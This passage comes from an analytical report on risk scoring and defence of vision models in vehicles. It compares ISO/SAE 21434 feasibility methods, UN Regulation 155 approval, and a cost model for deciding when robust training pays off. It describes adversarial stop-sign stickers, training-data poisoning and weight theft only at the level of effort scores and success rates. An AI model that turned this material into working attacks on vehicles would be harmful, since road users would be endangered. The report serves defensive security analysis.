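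The result depends heavily on a few judgements. If the original break-in took four months instead of one, its time score would rise from 4 to 17 and its total to 29. The attack would then rate "very low" even without a gateway, and segmentation would appear to make no difference. Valasek and Miller spent a year on the Jeep, which scores 19 points for time. Expert skill adds at least 6, so their attack would have rated "very low" under this method before they published it.

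The method also doesn't account for how often an attack works. The sticker's total of 11 measures the effort of making and placing it, but most of the stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed. Someone who only wants cars to miss a sign can cover it up, which scores 1, so the sticker is worth the trouble only if people must still see a normal sign. Breier and Hou use the five factors to identify cases like this, in which a simple attack makes a sophisticated one irrelevant.

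### Why analysts reach different ratings

The standard's other two example methods would rank the two attacks in the opposite order. One is based only on the attacker's route and rates network attacks "high", attacks from an adjacent network "medium", local attacks "low" and physical attacks "very low". The break-in through the cellular connection would rate "high". The sticker would rate "very low" if the analyst counts it as physical, which is debatable because the attacker never touches the car.

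The remaining method comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scheme for rating software flaws:

exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where V stands for the route, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user has to take part. For a physical attack V is 0.20, and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so the result can't exceed 0.91. Anything up to 1.05 counts as "very low". As Breier and Hou point out, this method gives every attack that needs physical access the lowest rating, however weak the component is.

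The attack-potential method can distinguish a weak component from a strong one, but its ratings are very sensitive to assumptions about the attacker. Breier and Hou scored an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to disrupt a chip while it checks its software. The same attack on the same kind of chip received all four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether anyone had already published the procedure. An owner working on their own car gets 0 points for window of opportunity, while a stranger who has to remove and replace a part unnoticed gets 10.

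Publication matters at least as much for stickers. Once someone has published a working pattern, a copycat needs only a printer and scores 1. To account for this, smart card evaluators rate the effort of creating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, a distinction ISO/SAE 21434 does not make.

Breier and Hou also propose that engineers give a hardware component no credit for resisting an attack until they have the required evidence. The same rule would suit segmentation, with injection keeping its score of 16 until someone had tested the gateway.

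### What UN Regulation 155 requires

These ratings have legal consequences, because many countries require type approval before a manufacturer can sell a new vehicle model. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a rule from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets the cybersecurity conditions for that approval. The manufacturer must:

- run a certified cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years until the last vehicle of that type is off the road
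- carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle's parts, their interactions and their connections to outside systems
- manage risks that come from suppliers
- put proportionate protections in place and test them before approval
- monitor vehicles after registration and respond to new threats within a reasonable time.

The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, and it must refuse approval if the manufacturer's assessment, protections or tests are inadequate. It concentrates on the risks that the assessment rates as high. If an attack's score is too low, the manufacturer may protect less against it and the authority may examine it less closely.

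*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says that manufacturers can map the regulation's requirements closely to ISO/SAE 21434. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and the sticker leaves every component working normally. But it defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, and misreading a stop sign is such an incident.

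### Published attempts to score attacks on models

*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) applies the attack-potential method to published attacks on cameras and image processing. It converts each paper's threat model into points, with 0 for black-box knowledge, 5 for grey-box and 11 for white-box. The table counts the 38 rated attacks by where each one starts.

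| Where the attack starts | Low risk (1–2) | Medium risk (3) | High risk (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Inside the system, after the sensor | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All four attacks with the maximum risk value of 5 start in front of the camera. This fits the comparison between the sticker and the injected perturbation, but it is also partly due to the scoring rules. Kühr and colleagues gave every remote attack 10 points for window of opportunity because the attacker first has to break in. Under that rule, the injection in the example would total 25 instead of 16 and rate "very low" before segmentation. They also left out time but kept thresholds designed for five factors, which makes attacks generally look more feasible.

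Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured an attacker's effort directly. They poisoned half of the training images for a sign classifier, which lowered its accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no sound way to combine these figures into one number. The figures omit the hardest part for an outsider, getting access to half of the training images.

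In an earlier scheme, described in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) define deployment scenarios, estimate the damage from the model's outputs in each, and weight it by the scenario's likelihood. This works well for fog or a dirty lens, since engineers can measure how often they occur. The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate because attackers choose when and where to act.

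Another way to assess feasibility is to try the attack. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, rebuilt a published white-box sticker attack on a sign classifier. Their version succeeded in 75% of simulated views, close to the original's 78%, but in only 55% when they used a different set of views. In another test, a change of perspective reduced success from 70% to 23%, and adding changes in colour, brightness and sticker angle reduced it to between 7% and 18%. In the laboratory, a small change in camera angle could determine whether a printed sticker worked.

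Hamon and Junklewitz were experts in both AI and security and had full knowledge of the model, but in limited time they could not develop a reliable way to produce such stickers. If making a dependable sticker takes several experts up to six months, the attack's score rises from 11 to 26 and its feasibility rating falls from "high" to "very low". However, their study covers only one attack, and once a determined attacker succeeds, others can copy the pattern.

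### When a robust model pays for itself

Feasibility scores don't include the price of protection. A robust model costs more to train and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare these costs with the harm from attacks, using five quantities:

- **A** is the accuracy of the ordinary model.
- **z** is the accuracy lost by making it robust.
- **p** is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
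- **cₙ** is the cost of an ordinary mistake.
- **cₐ** is the cost of a mistake that an attacker causes.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as ordinary ones. The expected costs per prediction are then:

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

Subtracting one from the other shows that the robust model is cheaper when

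cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is the harm from attacks that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the harm from its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the condition becomes z < pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of predictions, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 94.05%.

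Equal costs are often unrealistic. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If r is the ratio cₐ/cₙ, the condition becomes

z < rpA / (1 − p + rp).

The table shows the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of predictions that are attacks | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
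|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 | 86.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 | 47.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |

Both of the model's assumptions favour robustness, because real attacks often fail against ordinary models and robust models still have serious weaknesses. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was only 46% accurate under their strongest white-box attacks. If a robust model stops 46% of attacks, the limit with equal costs and a 1% attack rate falls from 0.95 to about 0.46 points.

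Training costs make robustness less attractive still. According to Raff and colleagues, robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. If D is the extra cost divided by the number of predictions the model will make, the robust model breaks even when

cₐp(A − z) − cₙ(1 − p)z = D.

The paper's version of this equation has a minus sign where its first equation implies a plus. This is probably a misprint, because its result for equal costs, c = D/(Ap − z), follows only from the plus. Suppose that robust training costs an extra $100,000 and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, and that the model makes a million predictions. Then D is $0.10 and Ap − z is 0.0045, so the robust model is cheaper only if a mistake costs more than about $22.

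Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their equation implies the opposite, because the limit pA rises with accuracy.

### How access control changes the calculation

Access control makes a robust model less worthwhile by lowering p, the share of predictions that are attacks. Suppose an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, and a robust model would lose 2 points of accuracy. The robust model is worthwhile if p is 1% or 0.1%, but not if it is 0.01%. On a service with a 1% attack rate, it would therefore still be worthwhile if identity checks stopped 90% of attacks, but not if they stopped 99%.

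An operator needs a rough estimate of p to use this result. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions against carefully verified labels. A successful attack shows up as an error, even if nobody recognises it as an attack. If 3,000 randomly chosen predictions contain no errors, successful attacks almost certainly make up less than 0.1% of the total. In practice the sample will also contain ordinary errors, and the operator has to examine the errors to get a useful upper limit on the share of successful attacks.

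Raff and colleagues also judged which attacks the average company should worry about:

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extracting training data or copying the model | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

An attack is "unrealistic" if it is unlikely unless the company is negligent, "solvable" if other tools can largely remove the risk, and "impractical" if it requires too much information to be worth the effort. Only "realistic" attacks justify a robust model.

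These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and parts of them are now outdated. The researchers argue that a thief would find it easier to build a model than to steal one, but Anthropic has since attributed more than 16 million exchanges to companies copying its models. "Impractical" is also a poor description of white-box evasion when the weights are public. Raff and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception for products that customers can take apart, such as antivirus software.

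### The case for assuming the worst

Many researchers reject relying on an attacker's lack of access. Under an old rule in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A neural network's weights make a poor key because they are identical in every copy of the product and the manufacturer can't change them quickly after a leak. If a carmaker's defence works only while the weights stay secret, one leak could make a million cars vulnerable on the same day.

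Outsiders can obtain a model's weights because companies publish them, ship them inside phones and cars, or lose them in break-ins. A carmaker's vision model may also pass through a software supplier and a cloud provider, each with employees who could copy it. Raff and colleagues themselves warn that attackers could compromise a model in the supply chain and then target every company that uses it.

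Some attackers need no access to the target model. The transfer attack of Jia and colleagues succeeded on more than half of the image pairs for each of five commercial models. Anyone beside the road can also present inputs to a vehicle's sensors, however well the manufacturer protects its network.

The low attack rate may not last either. The cost model assumes p is fixed, but attackers respond to what works. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their other security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option. They advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and they think governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models should consider it now. A company that waits for p to rise could face a long period of successful attacks while it develops and tests a robust replacement.

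### The case against assuming the worst

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that the assumptions in research are too favourable to attackers. Published studies often give attackers unrestricted access to the model, while reviewers expect a defence to stop every attack without help from the rest of the system. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolbox work by filtering the model's inputs or changing the model, and none uses the ordinary security measures that would surround it.

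The paper's main example is a 2023 attack on software that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detector's weights and knows some or all of the hospital's access log. An attacker with partial knowledge is assumed to know 30% of a week's entries, or about 24,700, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day for seven days would know of 140 patients. An IT employee might have the full log and the weights, but could probably bypass the detector.

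The same reasoning applies to some insiders, because someone with enough access to alter the camera feed may also be able to command the brakes. It doesn't apply when a supplier's employee copies the weights and gives them to someone who can print an adversarial pattern. That person has full knowledge of the model and needs no more access than a pedestrian has.

The cryptographic rule is a good argument against relying on secret weights, but not against access control in general. An authenticated camera link follows the rule because it stays secure even if the attacker knows everything about the design except the key. Stolen weights don't help an attacker forge images on that link.

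*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* also points out that attackers reveal themselves by sending many unusual queries before an attack. Detecting these queries helps little against attackers who adapt to the detector, like those in Feng and colleagues' work, or who practise on a surrogate model.

Access control offers no good way to protect sensors. If cross-checks with a map or another sensor aren't enough, the remaining options are to make the model more robust or to limit what the vehicle does based on sensor data.

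### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Much of this dispute is about testable facts. Engineers can measure how often a transfer attack works on a particular product, how much accuracy a robust model loses and whether a gateway stops a skilled intruder. They can estimate the current attack rate by auditing predictions. Nobody can measure next year's rate yet, and people who expect it to rise have a reason to invest in robustness early.

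Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Suppose two engineers agree that 0.01% of predictions are attacks and that a robust model would lose 2 points of accuracy. One considers a mistake caused by an attacker 10 times as bad as an ordinary one, so they would accept a loss of at most 0.095 points and would reject the robust model. The other considers it 1,000 times as bad, so they would accept a loss of up to 8.6 points and would choose the robust model.

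Expected harm also doesn't show who is put at risk. A robust sign recogniser that makes more mistakes when no one is attacking it slightly raises the risk to every passenger, while a standard one exposes a few people to a deliberate attack. Some people would choose whichever model causes fewer injuries in total. Others would accept more accidents to rule out a single attack that could hit a whole fleet at once.
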